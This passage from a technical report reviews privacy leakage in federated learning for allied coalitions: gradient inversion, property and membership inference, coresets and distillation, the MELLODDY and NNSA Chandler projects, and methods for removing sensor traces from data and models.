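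The attack failed on all three detectors when they were trained normally, producing only noise or faint colour. Valadi and colleagues think this is partly due to normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal values using the average and spread of the current input. This makes the gradient depend on the image in a more complicated way. When they fixed the rescaling in advance, they could make out faint shapes from the smallest detector, YOLOv8-nano, but developers don't normally train it that way.

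They also attacked five modern classifiers on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch stopped the leak.

These results are reassuring for allies who train large, modern models on detailed images, but the researchers tested only one target image in each setting. An older type of network leaked recognisable content from batches of 16 small images, and the researchers warn that medical projects often use small networks and low-resolution images like these. A coalition training a small classifier on low-resolution radar or infrared images could leak recognisable content too.

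The attacker also had no knowledge of what the victim's images looked like. A coalition partner could guide the search with a generator trained on its own images, as in model inversion. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be considerably stronger and exclude them from their conclusions. But the details in the reconstructed images may again come from the generator rather than the victim's data. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise in one such attack, the attack still produced plausible images of the right class.

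Attacks are also improving. *SPEAR++* (2025) reports a technique that largely removes the scaling problems of an earlier exact attack, but notes that it is "poorly understood when such attacks pose a realistic threat".

Overestimating the risk can also do harm. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that gradient inversion might expose patients' information, and the project ended without an extension. Their tests can't show whether the regulator was right, because they used images and the providers used tables of patient data.

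### Choosing between two kinds of chip

An attacker may not need a recognisable image to learn something about its source. In *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used gradient inversion to find out what kind of computer chip a partner's images showed. The set-up resembled a small coalition, with two participants who each had 50 simulated electron-microscope images. They trained a joint model to mark the circuit features in these images, using federated averaging for 200 rounds.

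The attacker intercepts one participant's update and divides the change in weights by an assumed step size to estimate the gradient. The attacker then runs gradient inversion twice, once assuming that the correct output is a known layout of a chip's metal layer, and once assuming that it is a layout of the diffusion layer, where the transistors are. If the metal layout gives a clearer reconstruction, the attacker concludes that the participant's images showed metal layers. Lee and colleagues report that the method could distinguish these layers, and could also distinguish chips made with a 32-nanometre process from those made with a 90-nanometre process.

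Each participant took ten training steps per round, so the attacker could only roughly estimate the gradient. Du and colleagues found that this many steps ruined reconstructions of photographs, but choosing between two candidates requires much less information.

The attacker needs only layouts of the kind that chip manufacturers supply to their customers, not images from the victim. A military partner might use public drawings of two radar antennas or two missile launchers in the same way. However, simulated images are more uniform than real ones, so the method might work less well on real photographs.

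### Inferring properties from updates

A partner can also train a classifier to recognise a property directly in the updates, as *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed. In its main experiments, two participants trained a joint model and exchanged a gradient after every batch. One, the attacker, subtracted its own contribution from each change in the joint model to obtain the other's.

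The attacker has its own data, some with the property and some without. In each round, it feeds batches of both kinds through the current joint model and records the gradients. It trains a classifier on these labelled gradients, then applies it to the victim's gradients. The joint training supplies the models, so the attacker doesn't need to train many copies of the target, as it would in an attack with shadow models. Training the classifier took less than a minute on average, without a graphics processor.

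The researchers measured the attack's success by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a batch with the property than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. When the joint model was learning to tell men from women, the attack detected batches of people wearing sunglasses with an AUC of 1.0 and batches of people wearing ordinary glasses with an AUC of 0.94. Sunglasses were almost uncorrelated with gender in the data, so the model's early layers had apparently learned to separate images by features that the task didn't require.

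Some attacks identified particular people. For three of the five people tested, the AUC was above 0.8 even when half the photographs in the batch showed somebody else. The attacker could also see when a person appeared in the victim's data, disappeared and came back. In a coalition, a similar attack might reveal the week an ally started using a new sensor or photographing a new base.

Models that process text or place names can leak more directly. They store a separate list of weights for each word or place, and training on a batch changes only the lists for the words or places in it, so an attacker can see which ones the batch included. To test whether a person's set of visited locations was in the training data, Melis and colleagues checked whether all of those locations appeared in one batch. The test found every set that was in the data. With 100 people per batch, 99% of the positive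 results were correct, but with 2,000 per batch only 62% were, because large batches contained many locations by chance.

The attack on images weakened as more participants joined. With 12 participants exchanging gradients, the AUC was around 0.8 for two properties, and it fell further with more participants. The attack could still recognise some online reviewers among 30 participants, probably because those reviewers used unusual combinations of words.

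Melis and colleagues also tested federated averaging with three and five participants, where the attacker sees only the combined result of everyone's local training. They tried to detect people who appeared in 80% of one participant's photographs. The attack detected two of these people but missed two others, although they had built all the classifiers the same way. They suggest that inference fails if the joint model doesn't represent a property's distinguishing features.

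A malicious partner can train its own copy of the model to do the main task and also recognise a property it wants to detect in other partners' data. When it sends in the resulting updates, the shared model becomes more likely to represent that property. In the two-party test, this made a person's photographs easier to detect.

### Age, accent and emotion in speech models

The properties that leak may depend on what the model had learned before joint training began. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* with three speech-to-text models, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper. Each simulated participant trained the model on one recording of one speaker and sent back the new weights.

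The attacker trained shadow models on public recordings of speakers with known attributes. For every block of weights in a model, it calculated the average, spread, minimum and maximum, which reduced Whisper's 244 million weights to 1,916 numbers. It then averaged these numbers over, say, native and non-native speakers, and assigned each victim to the group with the closer average. The table shows how often the attacker was right, compared with about half the time for guessing.

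| Attribute | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age: 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Accent: native or non-native | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria (a speech disorder) | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Emotion: calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Emotion: happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Emotion: calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% |
| Gender | 64% | 63% | 46% |

Gender hardly leaked, although it is one of the easiest things to hear in a voice. Al-Ali and colleagues think this is because the models' original training data already included many men and women. An accent that was rare in that data produces larger and more distinctive changes in the weights.

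The researchers tested this explanation on accents. The attack had identified each of ten accents in Wav2Vec2 at least 90% of the time. After they trained the starting model on 137 more recordings covering those accents, the attack identified none of them more than 20% of the time. Five accents that were missing from the extra training remained easy to identify.

The explanation is convincing for Wav2Vec2, which was trained on audiobooks read by native English speakers. It fits Whisper less well, because Whisper was trained on far more data in many languages, yet it still leaked accents, and it leaked emotions more than the other two models did. The test groups were also small, with 70 speakers for age and 15 for dysarthria.

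If the same thing happens with sensors, a new type of camera or receiver would be most exposed when its owner first used its data in joint training, because the model would not have been trained on anything like it. Training the starting model on similar recordings might help, but the owner of a secret sensor may be the only one who has them.

### Tracing a leak to a partner

An attacker who infers a property from combined updates may not learn whose data has it. If a server averages updates from ten participants and an attacker detects night images, the images could all belong to one participant or be spread across several. Melis and colleagues point out that the attacker then needs other information to identify the source, such as who knows the person in a photograph or who has just joined. In one of their tests, the attack's score jumped when a third participant joined with photographs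 of a particular person.

A partner can trace an inferred property to its source much more easily in a coalition than among thousands of phones, where each phone contributes a tiny part of the average and the server typically chooses a different random group each round. In a coalition of two, an inferred property that isn't in one partner's data must be in the other's. In a coalition of three, each partner has only two possible sources to consider, and often only one of them operates in the Arctic or flies a certain aircraft.

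Secure aggregation hides individual updates but may not stop an attacker from tracing information to a particular participant. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, exploit differences in who takes part in each round. Suppose an attacker scores each combined update for some property, and the scores add up across participants. If B and C together score 1, B and D score 0, and C and D score 1, then only C has the property. Kerkouche and colleagues used a more elaborate version, which allows for noise, to find out which participants had trained on a particular record.

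This attack wouldn't work if the same partners took part in every round, because every equation would contain the same sum. But if a broken satellite link made one partner miss a few rounds, that could give an attacker the variation in participation they need.

Removing names from updates doesn't protect partners much. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an attack that links anonymous updates from the same participant across rounds, because each participant's data leaves a persistent pattern in its gradients. In a small coalition, an attacker who could attribute one update to a partner might then be able to identify that partner's other updates.

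A server that knows which participant sent each update can infer more about individual participants. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) examines how a server with some records of a person could try to identify which organisations trained on other records of the same person. If the subject were a ship, a successful attack would show which allies had been tracking it. The server may also be able to estimate how many examples of each class a participant has, which, according to *Whispers of Data* (2025), can reveal an institution's preferences. For an intelligence agency, those numbers would indicate which targets it considers most important.

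Some leaks do harm even if nobody can tell which partner the data came from. For example, an enemy who learned that a coalition member had images of a hidden launch site could move the launchers.

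## Accuracy, cost and leakage when weights are exchanged instead of data

Shared data leak too, so attacks on weights and updates are not by themselves a reason for a coalition to share data instead. The partners also have to consider how accurate the joint model will be and how much they must transmit.

### A test of both approaches on the same data

*Sharing Models or Coresets* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares federated learning with sharing a coreset, a small set of points that represents a larger dataset. It measures accuracy, leakage and communication for both approaches. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the work.

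One dataset showed which of 446 places in Bangkok each user of a social network had visited. The model was trained to sort users into 30 types. Two nodes represented two partners, and each held 1,500 training records.

To build a coreset, each node groups similar records and replaces each group with its average, called a centre. Suppose a group contains two users whose records for three places are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), where 1 means a visit. Their centre is (1, 0.5, 1), which shows that both users visited the first and third places. The node then adds some real records, mostly ones far from their nearest centre.

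The attacker in this study attempts membership inference. It intercepts everything the nodes send and already knows 1,750 of the 3,000 training records and 1,750 records that the nodes didn't train on. It uses these to train a classifier that separates members from non-members. For federated learning, the classifier's inputs include the model's outputs, losses and gradients from five rounds. For the coreset, the inputs are the distances from a record to all the centres.

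Lu and colleagues tested the attacks on another 250 members and 250 non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with the shopping histories of 30,000 people, testing the attacks on 4,000 records.

| Data and method | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | Numbers transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations: federated, 33 rounds | 65.9% | 57.4% | 20.0 million |
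| Locations: coreset of 1,500 | 65.0% | 55% | 0.7 million |
| Locations: federated, 100 rounds | 70% | 73.8% | 60.5 million |
| Locations: coreset of 3,000 | 70% | 100% | 1.4 million |
| Purchases: federated, 30 rounds | 79.8% | 59.8% | 158.1 million |
| Purchases: coreset of 15,000 | 78.4% | 51% | 9.0 million |
| Purchases: federated, 100 rounds | 83.4% | 72.0% | 526.9 million |
| Purchases: coreset of 30,000 | 83.4% | 100% | 18.0 million |

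The two scores of 100% occur where the coreset contains all 3,000 training records, so the attacker has nothing left to infer. The coreset matched the accuracy of training on the raw data only when the nodes sent all of it, whereas federated learning matched it without sending any records.

At about 65% accuracy on the location data, the two methods leaked similar amounts. The gap was 2.4 percentage points, or 12 of 500 records, and chance would typically produce a gap of about three points. The purchase data provide better evidence because the gap there was 8.8 points on 4,000 records, about eight times what chance would typically produce.

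However, that comparison understates how much the coreset leaks. A third of its 15,000 points were real shopping records, so the nodes handed over a sixth of their training data. Lu and colleagues treated those records as already known to the attacker, and the 51% is the attack's accuracy on the others only. They also tested a coreset made only of centres. With both models about 75% accurate, the attack was right 51.9% of the time for the coreset and 55.4% for federated learning, a much smaller gap but still more than chance would explain.

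Even a coreset of centres may reveal more than these scores indicate. With 15,000 centres for 30,000 records, the average group contains only two people. If a group contains one person, its centre is that person's record.

The leakage measured for federated learning may also be too low, because the attacker used gradients from only five rounds and only the last layer. Stronger membership attacks, such as LiRA, have appeared since 2020.

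Stopping training early helped protect the training records. When Lu and colleagues stopped federated training on the location data after 33 rounds instead of 100, the model's accuracy fell by about four points and the attack's by more than 16. Allies could do the same without special software.

### When weights take more bandwidth than data

Federated learning needed far more communication than sending the raw data. The location model has about 151,000 weights. If two nodes each send and receive a copy in every round, they move about 605,000 numbers per round, or 60 million in 100 rounds. Sending all the training records once takes only 1.4 million numbers.

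Sharing images, however, can require moving more data than exchanging weights. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million values, so 6,000 such images contain 18 billion. An ally that sent and received a model with 11 million weights 100 times would move 2.2 billion numbers. Compressing the images would narrow the gap. For small records such as radio logs or text reports, a slow satellite link is a reason to share data rather than weights, if the partners are willing to disclose it.

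### Newer data summaries

The US-UK research programme DAIS ITA also developed a method that needs only one exchange, described in *One Shot Federation for Coalition Model Sharing*. Each partner sends a description of how its data are distributed, and a server generates artificial examples from these descriptions and trains the joint model on them. The programme rates the method's performance as equivalent to training on pooled data, but only as a laboratory demonstration. A description accurate enough to generate useful examples would probably also reveal which targets and conditions a partner's data cover.

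Dataset distillation is another way to produce artificial records. The owner adjusts a small set of synthetic images until a model trained on them develops nearly the same weights as a model trained on the real images. One such method reduced the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to 10,000 synthetic ones. A model trained on these was 85.5% accurate, compared with 84.8% for a model trained on the originals.

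Distilled images often look like noise, which has led some researchers to consider them private. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, argue that they are not, because they contain information about the weights of the owner's model. Their attack has three stages:

1. The attacker trains a model on the synthetic images and records how its loss falls. It compares this curve with curves from its own distilled datasets to identify the owner's model design and distillation method.
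2. It trains a model of that design on the synthetic images, which gives it an approximate copy of the owner's model. It uses the copy for membership inference.
3. It trains an image generator, guided by the copy, to produce images like those in the original training set.

Chen and colleagues report that all three stages worked, but in the third they count an image as recovered if the owner's model assigns it to the intended class. A realistic picture of a tank could pass that test without resembling any training image. The second stage is more troubling for a coalition, because a partner that sends distilled images to avoid sharing its weights may be sharing an approximate copy of them anyway.

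*One-shot Federated Learning via Synthetic Distiller-Distillate Communication* (2024) proposes that each participant build synthetic images from a coreset and send them once. The paper scores how closely the synthetic images resemble the originals, and compares the method with adding noise to images or averaging them in pairs. The proposed method gave better accuracy for a similar visual resemblance. But an image can look nothing like its source and still help an attacker, so resemblance scores need to be accompanied by attacks such as membership inference, which the paper also reports.

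### Why different sensors make averaging harder

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, both nodes held the same kind of data. Allies with different sensors face another problem when they average weights. Suppose a model multiplies an object's recorded brightness by one weight, and the correct answer for one object is 10. Ally A's camera records the object's brightness as 5, so training on A's images moves the weight towards 2. Ally B's camera records it as 10, so training on B's images moves the weight towards 1. The average weight, 1.5, gives 7.5 for A and 15 for B instead of 10.

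A larger network could learn to handle both cameras if it trained on all the images together, since every training step would take both into account. In federated learning, each ally takes many steps that suit only its own camera. A neuron may learn to detect wheels in one ally's model and bright metal edges in the other's, and the average of the two may detect neither well.

The problem is worse when the sensors produce different kinds of data. *A Multi-Modal Federated Learning Framework for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Büyüktaş, Sumbul and Demir, 2025) considers partners with either radar or optical satellite images. These often need different model designs with different numbers of weights, which a server can't average. The framework therefore gives each type of sensor its own backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. The server averages each backbone only among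 the partners with that type of sensor, while all partners share the final classifier.

This arrangement could make a secret sensor easier to study. If only one ally has radar images, its radar backbone isn't averaged with anyone else's, so the server receives weights trained on that ally's images alone. The choice of backbone also shows which type of sensor each partner used.

FedBN may improve both accuracy and confidentiality. Each partner keeps its own normalisation values and shares the other weights, which lets the model adjust to each sensor. It also keeps private the running averages that can show how bright or noisy a partner's images are.

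### Federated and pooled accuracy on satellite and aerial images

*FedRS-Bench* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy federated learning loses when images come from many sources. The study combined eight public collections of satellite and aerial images and divided them among 135 simulated participants, each with images from only one source. In some collections a pixel covers 10 metres of ground, and in others less than one. The model was trained to sort the images into 15 types of land, such as forest or farmland. Training ran for 500 rounds, with ten participants in each.

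The table shows accuracy on a test set with the same mix of sources as the original collections. ResNet-18 is the larger of the two models. SCAFFOLD is a version of federated learning that corrects each participant's training when it drifts from the joint model.

| Training method | ResNet-18 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| All images in one place | 79.2% | 62.2% |
| SCAFFOLD | 68.8% | 53.1% |
| Federated averaging | 62.3% | 54.9% |
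| Each participant alone, on average | 20.6% | 13.9% |

With ResNet-18, ordinary federated averaging lost 17 points compared with pooling the images, and SCAFFOLD recovered more than a third of the loss. In Sherpa.ai's drone experiment, where all the images came from similar cameras, the loss was much smaller, from 0.73 to 0.71 on its own scale. The difference is consistent with mixed sensors making averaging harder, but Zhao and colleagues also had far more participants, each with few images and often only some of the land types, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

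The loss in accuracy also depends on the test set. On a second test set, with equal numbers of images for each combination of source and land type, the small network was 57.4% accurate with federated averaging and 57.3% with pooled data. ResNet-18 was still about nine points less accurate with federated averaging than with pooled data.

The gain over training alone was large, but an ally would probably gain less. Participants had between 114 and 1,559 images each. Those with images from the European satellite collection had examples of only eight of the 15 land types in the test. A country with thousands of varied images would start with a better model.

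A coalition also can't assume that a more sophisticated method will help. FedDC and FedDyn, two methods designed for uneven data, reached only 10.9% and 15.5% accuracy with ResNet-18, worse than training alone. SCAFFOLD did best with ResNet-18 but did worse than ordinary averaging with the small network. Allies would need to test several methods on their own data, and each test would give the server and the other partners more updates to study.

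Starting from a publicly available model may be more dependable. Zhao and colleagues had participants train and share only the last layer of ResNet-50, a larger pre-trained network, and the best method reached 72.3% accuracy. Sharing only that layer also greatly reduces communication, because it has about 31,000 of the network's more than 20 million weights.

### Ten drug companies with secrets to keep

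In MELLODDY, a three-year European project, ten competing drug companies tested federated learning on data they treat as trade secrets, training models to predict how molecules behave. According to *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's main results paper, the data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements from over 40,000 types of laboratory test.

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes how the companies avoided revealing what they were looking for. Each model had a shared trunk, which turned a molecule's structure into features, and a private head, which used those features to predict the results of one company's tests. The companies combined their gradients for the trunk after every batch but never shared the heads. The same design would let an ally train on images of a secret target without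 adding the target to a shared class list, although the images would still affect the trunk.

All ten companies got better models, but the gains were small. The project measured them as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (joint score − score alone) / (1 − score alone)

The typical gain was 4% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 for identifying active molecules, and 2% of the gap for estimating how active they are. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the companies' starting scores as 0.6 to 0.8 for the first task and 0.3 to 0.4 for the second. A company that started at 0.70 on the first task would therefore have reached about 0.71, and one that started at 0.35 on the second would have reached about 0.36.

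The companies gained more in predicting toxicity and how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions also grew, typically by 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues. Adding more data kept improving the models, but with diminishing returns.

These figures compare joint training with training alone. No company would have agreed to pool its data, so nobody knows how much accuracy they lost by exchanging gradients instead. The gains may have been small because large companies already had plenty of data and their laboratory tests rarely matched. Allies with few examples of a shared target could gain more.

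The third year's training runs cost about $1.2 million in computing. A model typically needed around 20 passes through the data, and each pass took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, so training one model could take from a day and a half to almost 11 days.

### What the companies' privacy tests covered

MELLODDY's researchers tested whether a company could find out if a competitor had worked on a particular molecule, which might reveal the competitor's business strategy. Membership inference on one company's update was right more than 90% of the time, so the companies used secure aggregation.

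A company could still learn from the combined update that another company had used a particular molecule, but not which company. That anonymity depends on all ten companies taking part in every round, so Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that contracts could allow companies to join or leave only in groups. They judged the remaining risk acceptable, but it would be greater in a coalition of three.

The project concentrated on membership inference because it is a basic attack. Oldenhof and colleagues reason that if it fails, more ambitious attacks will probably fail too. This may be true of reconstruction, but it is less convincing for property inference, because an attacker can learn that half of an ally's images come from an infrared camera without being able to tell whether any particular image was in the training set.

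The researchers also assumed that the companies would follow the rules, since a company that sabotaged the model would lose its own benefit from it. They also relied on organisational checks. An outside firm audited the platform, each company's security experts reviewed the findings, and at least three companies had to approve any later change to the code. Allies could adopt these checks whatever sensors they use.

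Drug companies have continued with this approach. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a pilot called FAITE, in which five companies are testing federated learning on biological drugs such as antibodies. Marti Head of Amgen, one of the companies, says that differences in experimental conditions and test formats limit how well models work across organisations. Differences between sensors have a similar effect. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that joint training also can't compensate when the whole industry has too few observations, as with data on how well drugs work in patients. A coalition whose members all lack recordings of a new radar has the same problem.

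### Chandler and the US nuclear weapons laboratories

The closest published defence example is Chandler, a language model that the US nuclear weapons laboratories Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained together. The laboratories exchanged only weights, under a joint memorandum. Commercial models often answer the laboratories' specialised questions poorly because the relevant documents aren't public. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* announced a prototype in December 2025.

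*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the laboratories started with Llama 3 models of 1, 8 and 70 billion weights. Each laboratory trained its copy on its own supercomputer with Meta's Torchtitan program. NVFlare, NVIDIA's federated learning program, sent the weights through encrypted connections to a server for averaging. Carlson's diagram places the server at Sandia, so one of the partners operated it.

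The team also considered swarm learning, in which the laboratories send weights directly to each other and a randomly chosen laboratory averages them. This would have avoided a permanent server, but it needed too much memory for the larger models, because averaging requires several copies and a single copy of the largest model takes about 130 gigabytes.

For a public test, the team used about two billion tokens from scientific papers on arXiv. The papers all appeared after the Llama models' original training data ended, so the models couldn't already have learned from them. The team split the papers evenly into three, which gave Sandia 41,472 documents and 709 million tokens. Training made two passes through the text, and the laboratories averaged their models' weights over eight rounds. The table shows the training times in hours.

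| Model size | All the text in one place | Sandia's share only | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| 8 billion weights | 45 | 15 | 28 |
| 70 billion weights | 38 | 12 | Unfinished |

Federated training took less time than pooled training because three laboratories worked at the same time. Without delays, the 8-billion-weight model should have taken about 15 hours, as long as training on Sandia's share. It took 28 hours, and the extra 13 were presumably spent sending and averaging weights, waiting for the slowest laboratory and queueing for computer time, which Carlson says the federated times can include.

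Training made two passes over the data in eight rounds, so each update reflected a quarter of a laboratory's text, or nearly 180 million tokens at Sandia. An attacker would find it very hard to reconstruct documents from an update based on so many training steps. The finished model is more likely to leak text, by memorising passages and repeating them to users at another laboratory. Sandia Lab News says that further research will try to ensure that the model does not "memorize or replicate the shared data".

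One way to reduce memorisation is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* reports that LoRA reduced memorisation up to tenfold without much loss of performance. LoRA would also reduce how much data the laboratories have to send. A tenfold reduction in memorisation might still be too little if a single sentence reproduced by the model could disclose a weapon's design.

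Carlson says the public papers let the team compare the federated model's quality with that of a model trained on all the text, but he gives only training times and processing speeds. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the team and others, doesn't give quality scores or leakage tests for Chandler either.

The same paper does report on quality in a separate project, in which four US supercomputers jointly trained a language model with 7 billion weights on chemistry questions. Each site had a different type of question. Over eight rounds, the joint model's error on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it consistently outperformed the models that the sites trained alone. Partners with different specialities can therefore gain from exchanging weights. As with MELLODDY, the comparison doesn't show how well a model trained on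 pooled data would have done.

Training on evenly split public papers was also easier than the laboratories' real task. Their own documents are unevenly distributed, and Sandia's first set contained only about 150 million tokens, a small size that may make memorisation more likely.

The laboratories have nevertheless moved beyond the pilot. Kotevska and colleagues say the system now runs on larger classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and that the laboratories have used it to train models on proprietary data. To manage what the weights might disclose, the laboratories rely on security controls and review models before releasing them. The same paper lists measuring this leakage under realistic conditions among the unsolved problems for models of this size.

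## Removing sensor traces before data or models are shared

Before sharing either training data or model weights, coalition partners can try to remove the traces of their sensors. They can change the data before training, the training itself, or the weights afterwards. They can also release artificial data instead of the real recordings.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What usually remains |
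|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting metadata | Recordings with metadata | The same recordings without it | Everything in the recording itself |
| Degrading or resampling | Full-quality recordings | Coarser or noisier recordings | Wavelength bands, viewing angle, location |
| Harmonising | Recordings or features from several sensors | Versions with matching averages and spreads | Differences the correction ignores, such as sharpness |
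| Training a model to ignore the sensor | Recordings labelled by sensor | Features or weights that depend less on the sensor | Traces the training did not target |
| Altering finished weights | A trained model | The same model with slightly different weights | Traces that the owner's own test overlooks |
| Releasing synthetic data | Real recordings | Artificial recordings | Proportions, recurring marks, sometimes individual records |

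### Changing the data before training

Deleting metadata does almost no harm unless the model needs the time or position of a recording. In radio, the packets themselves can also contain identifying information, such as the sender's address. Shen, Zhang and colleagues removed this information in *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2022) by keeping only the preamble, a fixed sequence at the start of every packet.

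Resampling an image to larger pixels permanently removes detail. A partner can turn 10-centimetre pixels into 30-centimetre ones by replacing each three-by-three block of pixels with its average. Software can later add plausible detail, but it can't recover the original values.

The noise pattern of an individual camera may survive this averaging. Reducing a patch of 400 by 400 pixels to 133 by 133 blocks raises the typical chance correlation from 0.0025 to about 0.0075. If averaging weakens the camera's pattern and the random noise equally, a correlation of 0.05 with the right camera stays about the same, almost seven times the chance level. In practice it would probably fall somewhat, because averaging weakens the remnants of scenery less than it weakens the camera's pattern.

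A partner can also add noise to its data. Stock and colleagues did this to face photographs before training models to tell men from women. An attacker then tried to tell from the weights whether the people in the photographs were white, and was right 86.5% of the time when the images were unaltered. Adding noise across the whole image cut the attacker's accuracy to 52%, about as good as guessing, but made the model 13 percentage points less accurate. Scattering black and white pixels over the images cut the attacker's accuracy to 53% and lowered the model's accuracy by only 4.4 points. Mirroring the images made the model more accurate, but the attacker was still right 76.5% of the time.

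The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the defence. Stock and colleagues expect that an attacker would do better by adding the same noise to its shadow models' training data. A coalition partner would often know what its ally had done to the data, particularly if they had agreed on the procedure.

Harmonisation adjusts recordings from different sensors so that they have the same average and spread:

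x′ = μ_ref + σ_ref (x − μ_s) / σ_s

Here μ_s and σ_s are the average and standard deviation for one sensor, and μ_ref and σ_ref are the values that all the sensors should share. Suppose a camera's images have an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, and the shared values are 90 and 30. A pixel of 140 is one standard deviation above the camera's average, so it becomes 90 + 30 = 120.

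This hides differences in brightness or contrast but not in sharpness. It can also remove information the model needs. If one ally photographs snow and the other forest, part of the difference in brightness comes from the scenes rather than the sensors. Tao and colleagues found that harmonisation of brain scans left some information about the site.

The radio study shows that sensor traces can remain after careful standardisation. Shen and colleagues ran the same processing code on all their receivers, set them to the same sampling rate, corrected frequency offsets and scaled every signal to the same power. A model trained on signals from one receiver still failed on signals from others, so they also changed the training.

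### Training a model to ignore the receiver

Shen and colleagues wanted to identify ten low-power transmitters of the kind used in networks of sensors and household devices. They recorded each transmitter with 20 receivers of six models, from cheap ones to laboratory equipment. In the main tests, the transmitter was one metre from the receiver, which kept echoes from distorting the comparison.

Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each signal into a list of features. One classifier uses the features to predict the transmitter, and another uses them to predict the receiver. Both classifiers try to be accurate, but a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the receiver classifier's gradient before it reaches the feature extractor. The extractor's weights therefore move in the direction that makes the receiver harder to predict:

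θ ← θ − μ (g_tx − λ g_rx)

In this formula, θ is a weight in the feature extractor and μ is the step size. The gradients g_tx and g_rx show how the transmitter and receiver errors change with that weight, and λ sets the strength of the reversal. Suppose the weight is 0.50, the step size is 0.1, g_tx is 0.4, g_rx is 0.3 and λ is 1. The new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.49. Training for the transmitter alone would have moved the weight to 0.46, but would also have made the receiver easier to predict. After training, the developers discard the receiver classifier.

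A classifier trained in the ordinary way on signals from one cheap receiver identified the right transmitter about 90% of the time on that receiver's signals. Its accuracy fell to as low as 20% on signals from another receiver model, where guessing would achieve 10%. Training with gradient reversal on signals from five receiver models gave accuracy above 75% on all 20 receivers, and above 95% on all except those of the cheapest model. The receivers above 95% included three of a model absent from the training data.

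The variety of receivers used in training affected accuracy. When all five were of the same cheap model, the network was only about 50% accurate on a sixth receiver of that model, and it did very poorly on some of the other receivers. Allies with different equipment could supply this variety more easily than one country could. A recipient could also adapt the network to its own receiver. Further training on 20 packets from each transmitter raised accuracy by up to 40 percentage points on receivers where the network had done badly.

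Removing sensor traces can make a model more useful to an ally, because a model that relies on one receiver's quirks fails on another. But Shen and colleagues compared training on one receiver without gradient reversal to training on five with it, so some of the improvement they reported may come from the extra receivers.

Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained every version of their model on WiFi signals from the same five receivers and tested it on five others, using recordings from four days. Their own method splits the features into one half for the transmitter and one for the receiver. It applies gradient reversal to the transmitter half, pushes the two halves apart and groups each receiver's features together.

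| Training method | Average accuracy on new receivers |
|---|---|
| No reversal or separation | 75.1% |
| Gradient reversal only | 72.5% |
| Separation only | 76.9% |
| Gradient reversal and separation | 77.6% |
| Full method | 79.2% |

Gradient reversal on its own made the model worse, and the full method gained only about four points. In another test of the full method, accuracy peaked at 77.5% with the reversal strength, λ, at 0.1 and fell noticeably when λ was 2 or more. Pan and colleagues suggest that strong reversal also suppresses the transmitter's traces.

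A partner that shared the weights of this design would give its ally a tool designed to distinguish receivers, because the feature extractor still computes the receiver half of the features after training. The owner would have to remove that half before sharing the weights and test what the rest still revealed.

A method from late 2025 doesn't need a receiver classifier. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, give the network pairs of signals from the same transmitter, recorded by two different receivers. Training rewards it for producing similar features for both. They first convert the signals into spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is over time. On a logarithmic scale, the different influences on a strong signal roughly add up:

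log |recording| ≈ log |receiver| + log |path through the air| + log |transmitter|

Only the transmitter's part is the same in both recordings, so the network learns to rely on it. When someone carried the transmitters around a building, the model was over 85% accurate on all six test receivers, five of which were not in the training data. On the 20 receivers from the 2022 study, this method did slightly better than gradient reversal in most cases.

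Ma and colleagues also found that their model was less accurate when they cleaned the data further by dividing neighbouring time slices of the spectrogram. The division cancels much of the effect of the path through the air, but they suspect that it also erases some of the transmitter's traces.

A partner could use this method to hide a secret receiver without sharing its recordings, as long as it also had an ordinary receiver to record the same transmitters. But all three teams measured only how accurately their models identified transmitters, not whether someone could still identify the receiver from the features or weights. A receiver classifier that fails during training doesn't prove that the traces are gone, because an ally could train a stronger classifier on the finished features.

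### Why useful features reveal more than the answer

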